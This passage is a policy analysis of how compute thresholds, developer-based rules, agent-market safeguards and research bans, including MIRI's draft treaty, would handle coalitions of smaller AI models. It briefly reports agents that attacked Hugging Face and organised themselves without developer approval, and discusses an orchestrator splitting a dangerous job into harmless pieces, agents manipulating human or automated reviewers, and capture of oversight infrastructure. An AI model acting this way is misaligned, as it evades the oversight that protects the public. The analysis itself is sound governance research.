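This is hard to test, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, but a model trained with less compute would qualify if it proved widely capable. The company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, called its provider, has to document the model for regulators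 and for businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Companies plan their compute in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training finishes.

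A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. The model's safeguards are not valid grounds, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, number of users and access to tools. Access to tools could matter for a coalition because one member might count as a tool of another, but the Commission would still be designating a single model.

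These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €50 million, nearly a third of its annual sales. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

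### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model has to publish a report when releasing it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

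Further duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. In an early count, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found only three models that met both the compute and revenue tests.

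California's legislators expected these definitions to become outdated. In the law's findings, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may become dangerous enough to need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

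New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. An earlier version covered only models that both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version uses California's definition (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Unlike California, New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

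By August 2026, three states had enacted laws of this general kind and Congress was considering several measures, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. The group also said the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A government that decides case by case can respond to any kind of system, including a coalition, but developers cannot know in advance what it will object to.

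### Six models and a seventh firm

Suppose six unrelated companies each train a language model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offer it to businesses in the EU. A seventh company, which has never trained a model, buys access to all six, writes an orchestrator and sells the combination as one service. The six training runs total 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The guidelines have no rule for combining the compute of the six training runs in this case. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, so six separate runs produce six models. Each used between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so the six companies have the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data, but none has to assess systemic risk.

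The seventh firm is the provider of a system, and its duties depend mostly on what the service is for. A service that screens job applicants faces strict requirements, which the EU is still phasing in, while one that writes financial reports may only have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, or do little more than that. Nobody has to evaluate the assembled service for the dangers the Act associates with the most advanced models.

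The guidelines' rule for groups of developers doesn't cover the example, which has six models with one developer each. The rule is for a single model with many developers. If a consortium has a model developed for it and puts that model on the market, the coordinator will usually be the provider. The Commission could try to designate one of the six models, but it would struggle to justify singling out a model that is unremarkable by itself. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

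The result changes if the seventh firm merges the six sets of weights into one network. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the merged weights, so the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies. This case is mostly theoretical, because engineers can't usefully merge networks with different structures.

A firm that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Merging models takes almost no compute, so the seventh firm might argue that it is not the provider of the merged model. The rules are probably better read as making it the provider, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for that model.

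The firm could also train a new model to imitate the coalition's answers. It would have to count the compute for that training and, if it kept the answers private, for generating them, but not the compute the six companies used to train the original models. Suppose it uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate the answers and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the new model.

| What the seventh firm does with the six models | Training compute that counts | Above 10²⁵? |
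|---|---|---|
| Connects them with an orchestrator | 6 × 10²⁴ for each, separately | No |
| Merges their weights | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Trains a new model on their answers | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No |

The three products might have similar abilities, but only the merged model crosses the threshold.

The firm might fine-tune one of the six models to make it a better orchestrator. If it used less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the model's original training compute, its legal position would not change. Above that, the firm would become the provider of the modified model, but its duties would cover only the changes. Above 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model's total training compute would pass 10²⁵ FLOP and the heavier duties would begin.

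California's law would not apply to anyone in the example. Each model has only 6 per cent of the compute needed to reach the law's threshold, and all six together have 36 per cent. Even if the law allowed regulators to add models' compute together, it would take 17 models of this size to exceed the threshold.

### When one member crosses the threshold

Now suppose that one of the six models, A, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The seventh firm's duties don't change, but A's developer has to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, including after another company builds A into a product. That developer may know nothing about the other five models, so it can test A thoroughly and still miss what the combination can do.

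Oversight would be better if A's developer had also built the combined service. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also monitors systems when the same provider developed both the system and its model. It could then examine both A and the service, and one company would be answerable for the whole.

Under California law, if A passes 10²⁶ operations and a large developer owns it, that developer has the full set of duties. The seventh firm does not, even if it fine-tunes A, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or plan to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

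SB 53 also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This is reasonable when, for example, a faulty payment program causes the loss. Its effect is less clear when A acts as orchestrator, dividing a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces and sending them to the other models. A performs none of the harmful steps, but the job might fail without it. A court that did not count orchestration as a material contribution might excuse A's developer too easily.

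### More computation at the time of use

A coalition can also become more capable when its operator lets it use more computation. Suppose each of the six models has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

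If the seventh firm instead lets the models work on one problem until they have written 50 million tokens, the job takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much. This may let the coalition solve problems that it could never solve in a short answer. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so it is no closer to any threshold.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 to show that this gap matters for single models too. OpenAI released o1 around the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047, in September 2024. That earlier bill had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. o1 did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming because it had learned to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at these subjects, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.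 Within months, o3-mini had matched the full-sized o1.

Caputo (2025) argues that regulators can follow large pre-training runs by tracking the resources these runs need, and can roughly predict the resulting abilities from the runs' scale. If progress comes increasingly from other methods, regulators lose much of this advance warning.

A threshold for the computation used to run models would be hard to design. The long job in the example takes as much computation as 100,000 short answers, which a popular service might give in an afternoon, so a threshold on a company's total would mainly identify companies with many customers. A threshold per job would be closer to the concern, but it would depend on what counts as one job, and a firm could report a large job as several smaller ones.

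Even training compute is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed runs, the generation of artificial training data, or learning after release, and they worry that states will answer differently. The Commission has answered some of these questions for the EU. It counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data that the developer later discards, but excludes experiments that only inform the researchers. California's definition does not mention artificial data, so the same model could have different totals under EU and California law.

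### The case for a first filter

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and abilities. It prefers this measure because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also do so before training, when there is no finished model to test.

These are good reasons to use a threshold as a first filter before closer examination. Suppose 20 of the 400 general-purpose models on the market are dangerous, and a threshold selects 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. The regulator's experts can then study 50 models carefully instead of 400 superficially, and they might catch the other two by using the power to designate smaller models. But if the danger comes from combining models that are each harmless, examining them one at a time will miss it, even if the experts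 study all 400.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules for AI are clearer and cheaper to enforce than broad principles, but become outdated sooner and encourage companies to follow the wording rather than the purpose. It recommends starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as regulators learn. A legislature could combine the two by using a compute threshold to decide which developers to supervise closely, while requiring anyone who connects powerful models to test the combined system. The testing requirement would apply to the seventh firm, but regulators would need to decide which models count as powerful and how much testing is enough.

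So far, the best composite systems have included models that the EU's threshold would probably cover. Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, and Johan Land's system relied mainly on GPT-5.2. Google and OpenAI have not published these models' training compute, but it almost certainly exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP for both. Kim and colleagues' experiments with mixed groups also suggest that weak members are hard to make up for.

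This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who wants a high score will use the best models available, and that choice doesn't show how well a coalition would do without those models. A direct test would build a coalition only from models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and compare it, in many fields, with the best single model above that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model, but do not test this.

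Small models are also improving. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP about six months later using only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If progress were nine times slower, as one critic thinks possible, this would take more than four and a half years. In either case, a fixed threshold will eventually exclude models as good as those it once covered, and developers could build a coalition from them. The Commission can lower the threshold, but this would also cover more models that pose little danger.

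### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies instead of particular models, which would avoid the need to decide whether a modified model counts as new. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general models. A covered company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. It might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase those abilities, whether the decision involved a new model or a new combination of old ones.

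Company-wide rules would work well for systems whose parts all belong to one company. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is very dangerous alone. A compute threshold might lead regulators to examine only the agent, but company-wide rules would cover both models. They would also cover large groups of agents inside one laboratory, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

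These laws would do much less about the six-model coalition. Suppose each of the six companies spends $200 million a year on research and development, and the seventh firm spends $20 million on connecting their models. Together they spend $1.22 billion, but none comes close to the limit. The seventh firm's spending might not count, since the sample wording covers work intended to "develop or train" models and the firm only connects them.

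Ball and Ramakrishnan consider companies that split themselves up to stay below the limit. They point out that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as banking's tests of common control. Those tests help when one owner controls several companies. The six developers in the example are independent businesses that share a customer, and they aren't trying to evade the limit.

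A legislature could lower the limit and count spending on integration, but the law would then cover many ordinary companies, such as a bank whose software department connects a few agents to write financial reports. California instead applies its full set of duties only to developers that pass both its compute and revenue tests, though those that pass only the compute test still have some duties.

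Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If such systems became common, governments might turn to strict controls on who could possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier AI. This protection would be useful against a coalition no matter who had built it, but it would not help anyone detect the coalition.

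### Regulating the connections between agents

Tomašev and colleagues would regulate how agents interact, through four layers of protection around their proposed market:

- **Market design** sets the rules for trading, including access limits, penalties and automatic halts.
- **Baseline agent safety** sets the standards that each agent must meet before it can join.
- **Monitoring and oversight** looks for dangerous behaviour or sudden gains in the group's ability.
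- **Regulatory mechanisms** add legal liability, insurance and international agreements from outside the market.

Agents based on the six models would each need a certificate of resistance to manipulation before joining this market. Authorised people would have to be able to stop each agent and any work it had passed to others. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, that limited which tools and information it could use. Barriers between parts of the market could make an agent that ran code go through a monitored gateway to call one that held data.

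If monitors saw a sudden jump in the group's abilities or its share of the available compute, the market could raise its transaction costs, limit its requests or quarantine some of its members. In an emergency, the market could pause all non-essential activity until someone had investigated.

This approach suits the six-model case better than compute thresholds or rules for large developers, because the response depends on what the agents do together. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Regulators can record the messages between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one neural network.

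But the protections work only if agents use the market. Safety checks take time and computation, so agents outside the market may be cheaper and faster. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but acknowledge that this remains a difficult problem because it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex job in advance.

They also want people to approve actions that affect the outside world, and warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate those people. If 1,000 agents each proposed one such action a minute and each review took two minutes, the market would need 2,000 reviewers working at once. Automated reviewers could help, but someone would have to make sure that the agents could not manipulate them either.

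### Coalitions with no responsible firm

Regulators could at least start with the seventh firm. Without it, agents from the six companies might find one another through a directory and form a new group for each customer. Under the EU's rules, each company would remain responsible for its own model or agent, but no company would be the obvious provider of the whole group. Rules for large developers would not help either, because the group is not a company.

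Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity without first dividing the blame among its employees. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a group of agents may break up as soon as the job is done, whereas a company usually has a registered address, assets and directors, and still exists when the victim goes to court.

The proposed market would deal with part of this problem by tying every agent to a legal owner and requiring deposits for high-risk work. If each of the six owners deposited €100,000 and their agents together caused €5 million of damage, the deposits would cover 12 per cent of it. Insurance could cover more, but insurers would have to price the risk of combinations that nobody had tried.

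Blame is hard to divide among the owners for much the same reason that credit for Watson was. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, which amounts to a removal test. If a harmful job needed agent A and either B or C, and all three took part, only A would be responsible under the removal test. Under the Shapley value, B and C would also each bear a sixth of the responsibility. Courts have other ways to handle such cases, but any fair method would need reliable records of what each agent did.

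The market would need someone to keep those records, run the registry of identities and decide when to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this central infrastructure and then disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

Capture is especially serious because it could disable all four layers at once, and they are meant to back one another up. If each layer independently missed one dangerous event in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if there were a 1 per cent chance that someone had captured the infrastructure and disabled every layer, the overall chance of missing the event would be about one in 100. Dividing control among several operators would make capture harder, but would also make it harder to stop the whole market quickly in an emergency.

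## Proposals to restrict particular lines of research

A market can pause a group of agents only after someone has built them. Governments could intervene earlier by restricting the research behind the agents, but they would have to decide which research to restrict.

Sotala and Yampolskiy collected several early proposals. Yampolskiy had earlier proposed review boards for AI research, similar to the university boards that review medical and social research. If a board judged a project to be related to AGI, it could impose anything from supervision or a funding limit to a complete ban, while encouraging work on safety. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, suggested a federal board that would review projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

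Posner's board would look for danger rather than AGI, so it could in principle stop a dangerous component of a coalition. But a board that reviews projects one at a time would struggle to see the danger, because a component's contribution depends on which other components exist.

In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, Wilson (2013) pointed out that countries were largely free to develop such technologies without safeguards. He proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, every member state would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also set up ethical oversight of researchers and some oversight of scientific publications. An article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies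 considers the UN Environment Programme as a home for this work, but AI seems to fall outside its mandate, so a new international body may be the better option.

### Which progress to slow down

Boards and research funding could both support what Bostrom called differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies safer. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that nobody knows which technologies are dangerous and which are beneficial.

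It is hard to tell which research is dangerous enough to restrict, even within AGI research itself. One view is that AGI research is dangerous and should wait until people know which designs are safe. The opposite view is that developers should press ahead while hardware and tools are still primitive, because progress will then be slow enough to manage. Research on components is at least as hard to classify. A better theorem prover could help engineers verify that software is safe, or it could give a coalition of systems the mathematical ability it lacked.

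Some writers would avoid choosing which research to restrict by leaving AGI research unregulated and funding safety research instead. This does less harm if the government guesses wrong, but it would not stop a dangerous project. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favour regulation but say the most effective kind remains unclear.

### The line between narrow AI and AGI

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt doubted that governments could regulate AGI research at all. They were developing an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, so a ban would have affected them directly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they say they believe narrow AI and AGI really differ, but that the difference would be hard to turn into a rigorous test. The difficult cases are "proto-AGI" systems, which are not general but are large steps towards generality. Goertzel and Pitt ask how intelligent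 a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. About a dozen AGI experts had met largely to devise tests of this kind and reached no definite conclusion.

In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects many small improvements to keep blurring the line. That seems right, but regulation would still be possible, because laws often draw a somewhat arbitrary line through a gradual change, as compute thresholds do.

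Coalitions raise a harder problem because every member could count as narrow AI, even if everyone agreed on a perfect test for AGI.

Goertzel and Pitt also argue that a failed ban could be riskier than no ban. If only some countries obeyed it, the research would move to places where developers might care less about safety. Governments can often detect a foreign nuclear test from a distance, but a software project would be much harder to detect. Enforcement at home would also be difficult. For example, a government that allowed hedge funds to use only simple statistics would have to notice when a programmer quietly substituted a machine-learning model.

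### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, has published a much more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement day to day.

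| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval from US and Chinese inspectors, under monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

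The Technical Body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would be just small enough to escape monitoring. Running at full speed, it would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

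The separate limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models can be freely downloaded, so governments cannot realistically stop people from using them, but they can make it harder to improve the models substantially.

The six companies in the earlier example each used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the proposed maximum. This agreement would bar them from training new models of that size. But if they had trained the six models before it took effect, they could keep running them, and the training limits would not stop the seventh firm from connecting them.

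### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues recognise that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it mainly because better methods would gradually undermine the limits on computation. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or 81-fold in four years. A week-long run that had needed 16 H100s would then need only a fifth of one, roughly the power of a good home computer. Inspectors cannot monitor every home computer, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try.

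Their second reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They use the older estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. The later estimate for large models is a factor of 352, which would equal more than five years. If that uncertain estimate is roughly right, the case for restricting research is stronger than they make it. They also worry that a quite different approach to AI might succeed with far less compute, in which case limits on training would do little.

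### What counts as restricted research

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the compute limits
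- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific application is exempt if it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' examples are medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

The Technical Body's Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent banned work, and could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. Each member country would appoint a representative to the division, which could update the definitions as the field changed. According to MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, members of the Executive Council could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Technical Body's director-general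 could change key thresholds for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

This gives officials wide discretion, and the drafters have acknowledged that they do not yet have good answers on the details of Article VIII. Companies that wanted a narrower definition would also pressure officials. For now, the definition therefore matters less than who would apply it and how well they could resist that pressure.

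The history of language models offers a rough test of how well officials might judge which research to restrict. If Article VIII had been in force in 2017, they might well have exempted the transformer as a way to improve machine translation, and perhaps learning from human preferences as safety research. The rule would probably not have covered early graphics chips either, though it would cover the AI chips developed from them. Officials could have corrected their mistakes later, but researchers would still have known any method already published.

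The draft's second safeguard would have worked better. It lets training runs above 10²² FLOP use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors would not have to work out whether a new method was dangerous. The transformer's inventors could still have run their experiment without permission. Even on eight H100s, which are much faster than the chips they had, three and a half days of training would have used only about a quarter of 10²² FLOP. But scaling the method up, which produced its largest gains, would have required approval.

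The approved list would be much less useful against a coalition of small, specialized systems. If each system took less than 10²² FLOP to train, its developers could use any method unless Article VIII banned the research itself.

Another suggested rule is to ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This would have banned the transformer, which worked for parsing as well as translation, and the molecular-biology algorithm that IBM used in Watson. That algorithm was far from general intelligence, so the rule would restrict a lot of harmless work.

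### Bans defined by outcome

A treaty could instead prohibit superintelligence itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because the definition depends on what a system could do, it could apply to a coalition as easily as to a single model.

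One lawyer has argued against defining an "AGI ban" in this way, by the outcome it is meant to prevent, because the law needs to act before the harm occurs and so has to prohibit identifiable steps that lead there. An outcome-based definition doesn't tell researchers whether a planned experiment is legal. A prosecutor would have to prove what an untested system could do, since a demonstration would come too late to prevent the harm.

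The treaty's drafters partly solve this problem with a legal presumption that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor then only has to prove how much compute the accused used. The drafters describe their numerical limits as guesses, but people know what they may do even if a limit is badly chosen.

The presumption would not help with a coalition whose members all stayed within the limits. Those systems might together meet the definition of superintelligence once somebody connected them, although nobody had previously done anything the treaty identified as suspicious.

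Article VIII has some of the same weakness. It restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop more capable general AI, but researchers often cannot tell how much compute a method will save until they try it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, but the biologists there had an easier task. They agreed to avoid certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and a scientist could tell beforehand whether an experiment was on the list.

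### Banning programmes at random

How much good could a regulator do without knowing which research mattered? Suppose that 20 research programmes produce components, and a regulator bans five of them at random. The coalition cannot do without three of the 20. The chance that all three escape the ban is

(15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18) ≈ 0.40,

so the regulator has about a 60 per cent chance of stopping the coalition.

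Suppose that the coalition still has three needs, but either of two programmes can meet each one. To block the coalition, the regulator has to ban both programmes in at least one pair. The chance of banning both in a particular pair is (5/20) × (4/19), or about 5.3 per cent. Adding the chances for the three pairs gives 15.8 per cent, and subtracting the small chance of banning two full pairs, which the sum counts twice, leaves about 15 per cent.

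A ban is therefore easier with complements, because losing any one of them stops the whole, and harder with substitutes. The next table extends the example, and its third column covers the case where the regulator knows enough to rule out ten irrelevant programmes before choosing five from the rest.

| What the coalition needs | Chance of stopping it with 5 random bans | Chance after ruling out 10 irrelevant programmes | Random bans needed for a 90% chance |
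|---|---|---|---|
| Three indispensable programmes | 60% | 92% | 11 |
| Three needs, with two possible programmes for each | 15% | 60% | 15 |
| Three needs, with three possible programmes for each | 3% | 25% | 16 |

Expert maps of which advances depend on which others could help supply some very valuable knowledge, if the experts are right.

A regulator who is wrong about which programmes matter can do worse than one who chooses at random. Suppose three of 20 programmes are indispensable, and the regulator restricts five picked at random from the ten that look most like AGI research. If only one of the indispensable programmes is among those ten, the chance of stopping the coalition is 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the five are picked at random from all 20. If none of the three is among the ten, the chance is zero. Indispensable programmes may not look like AGI research if the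 people running them have other aims.

The calculation also assumes that every ban works everywhere. If each ban has a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of stopping the coalition with three indispensable programmes falls from 60 per cent to 34 per cent. Even a successful ban may only delay the coalition, since somebody could eventually invent a substitute.

Real components probably vary widely in how replaceable they are. Watson's individual scorers had close substitutes, and a general language model can now replace many specialized components. Advanced chips are much harder to replace. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. A regulator who knows about such a bottleneck can target it instead of choosing at random. Controls on chips are therefore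 more likely to work than bans on research, as long as dangerous systems need many chips.

### The cost of guessing wrong

In the first version of the example, a regulator who bans five programmes at random will on average ban 4.25 that the coalition did not need. If those programmes were producing better medical scans or safer cars, patients and drivers would lose those improvements. To raise the chance of success to 90 per cent, the regulator would have to ban more than half of all the programmes.

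Substitutes also make it more likely that a ban does harm overall. Suppose a failed ban, by driving research into less careful hands, does a fifth as much harm as a successful ban does good. With three indispensable programmes, the expected benefit is 0.60 − 0.40/5, or 0.52 of the benefit of certain success, before counting any lost research. With two possible programmes for each need, it is 0.15 − 0.85/5, or −0.02. The ban would then be slightly harmful even if the lost research were worth nothing. (The one-fifth is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.)

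Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would also give up some useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think these drawbacks are justified because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. On that view, a 15 per cent chance of preventing disaster might justify losing a lot of research, if a failed ban did little harm. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller would want the ban to have a better chance of working.

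Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be fairly broad within it. This is plausible if the danger comes from training larger and better general models. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could stay in contact with a good share of them through interviews, auditors and checks on where they work.

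Monitoring researchers is less plausible if a coalition can use components from many fields. Scher and colleagues estimate attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. Those figures leave out people like the molecular biologists whose algorithm ended up in Watson. To cover everyone who might produce a useful component, a government would have to monitor much of science.

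Limits on large models might even encourage coalitions. Keep The Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that companies facing compute caps would focus on making smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised. He sees this as an advantage, and for most purposes it probably would be. But it would also give a coalition more good specialists to choose from, and the caps would hold back the general models that might otherwise replace them. Governments that adopt caps would therefore have more reason to test combinations of smaller systems.

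### Would integration be a better target?

A coalition could be built from many different components, but someone or something has to connect them. If nothing could substitute for integration, a regulator could stop the coalition in the example with one ban, rather than relying on five that might not work.

It is unclear whether the existing drafts would restrict work like Poetiq's or Johan Land's. The four kinds of research listed in Article VIII concern training methods and chips, but Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban would also need to cover advances in how people run models, which might include a better orchestrator. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the definition of methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

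A ban on integration research would have serious problems even if clearly worded. Connecting programs is a large part of ordinary software work, so the ban could cover even the agents a bank uses for financial reports. Land worked alone, so inspectors looking for large organisations or large training runs would have missed him. Capable general models, which are already on the market, may also be able to substitute for integration research by doing the integration themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did on a small scale in its maze game.

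Limits on the connections between chips would not help much either. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could allow slow connections, which are fast enough to run a model but not to train one. Agents that exchange text need very little capacity. The 50 million tokens in the earlier example of a long job come to roughly 200 megabytes, about the size of a short video.

Restricting the operation of large groups of capable agents is more promising. MIRI's draft would already require a group that needed more than 16 H100s in one place to run in a monitored facility. Inspectors could require the operator to declare what the chips were doing, and could rerun some of the work to check. The bank would be unaffected if its agents ran on a small server, and researchers could still study how to combine models.

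Scher and colleagues warn that checking what a running model is doing is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. They focused on training partly because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance superintelligence much just by running. That judgement is more than a year old, and in the attack on Hugging Face since then, hundreds of agents organised themselves during a test without their developer's approval. Inspectors would have to examine what the agents sent one another as well as how many chips they used, and might still miss a group spread across many small servers.
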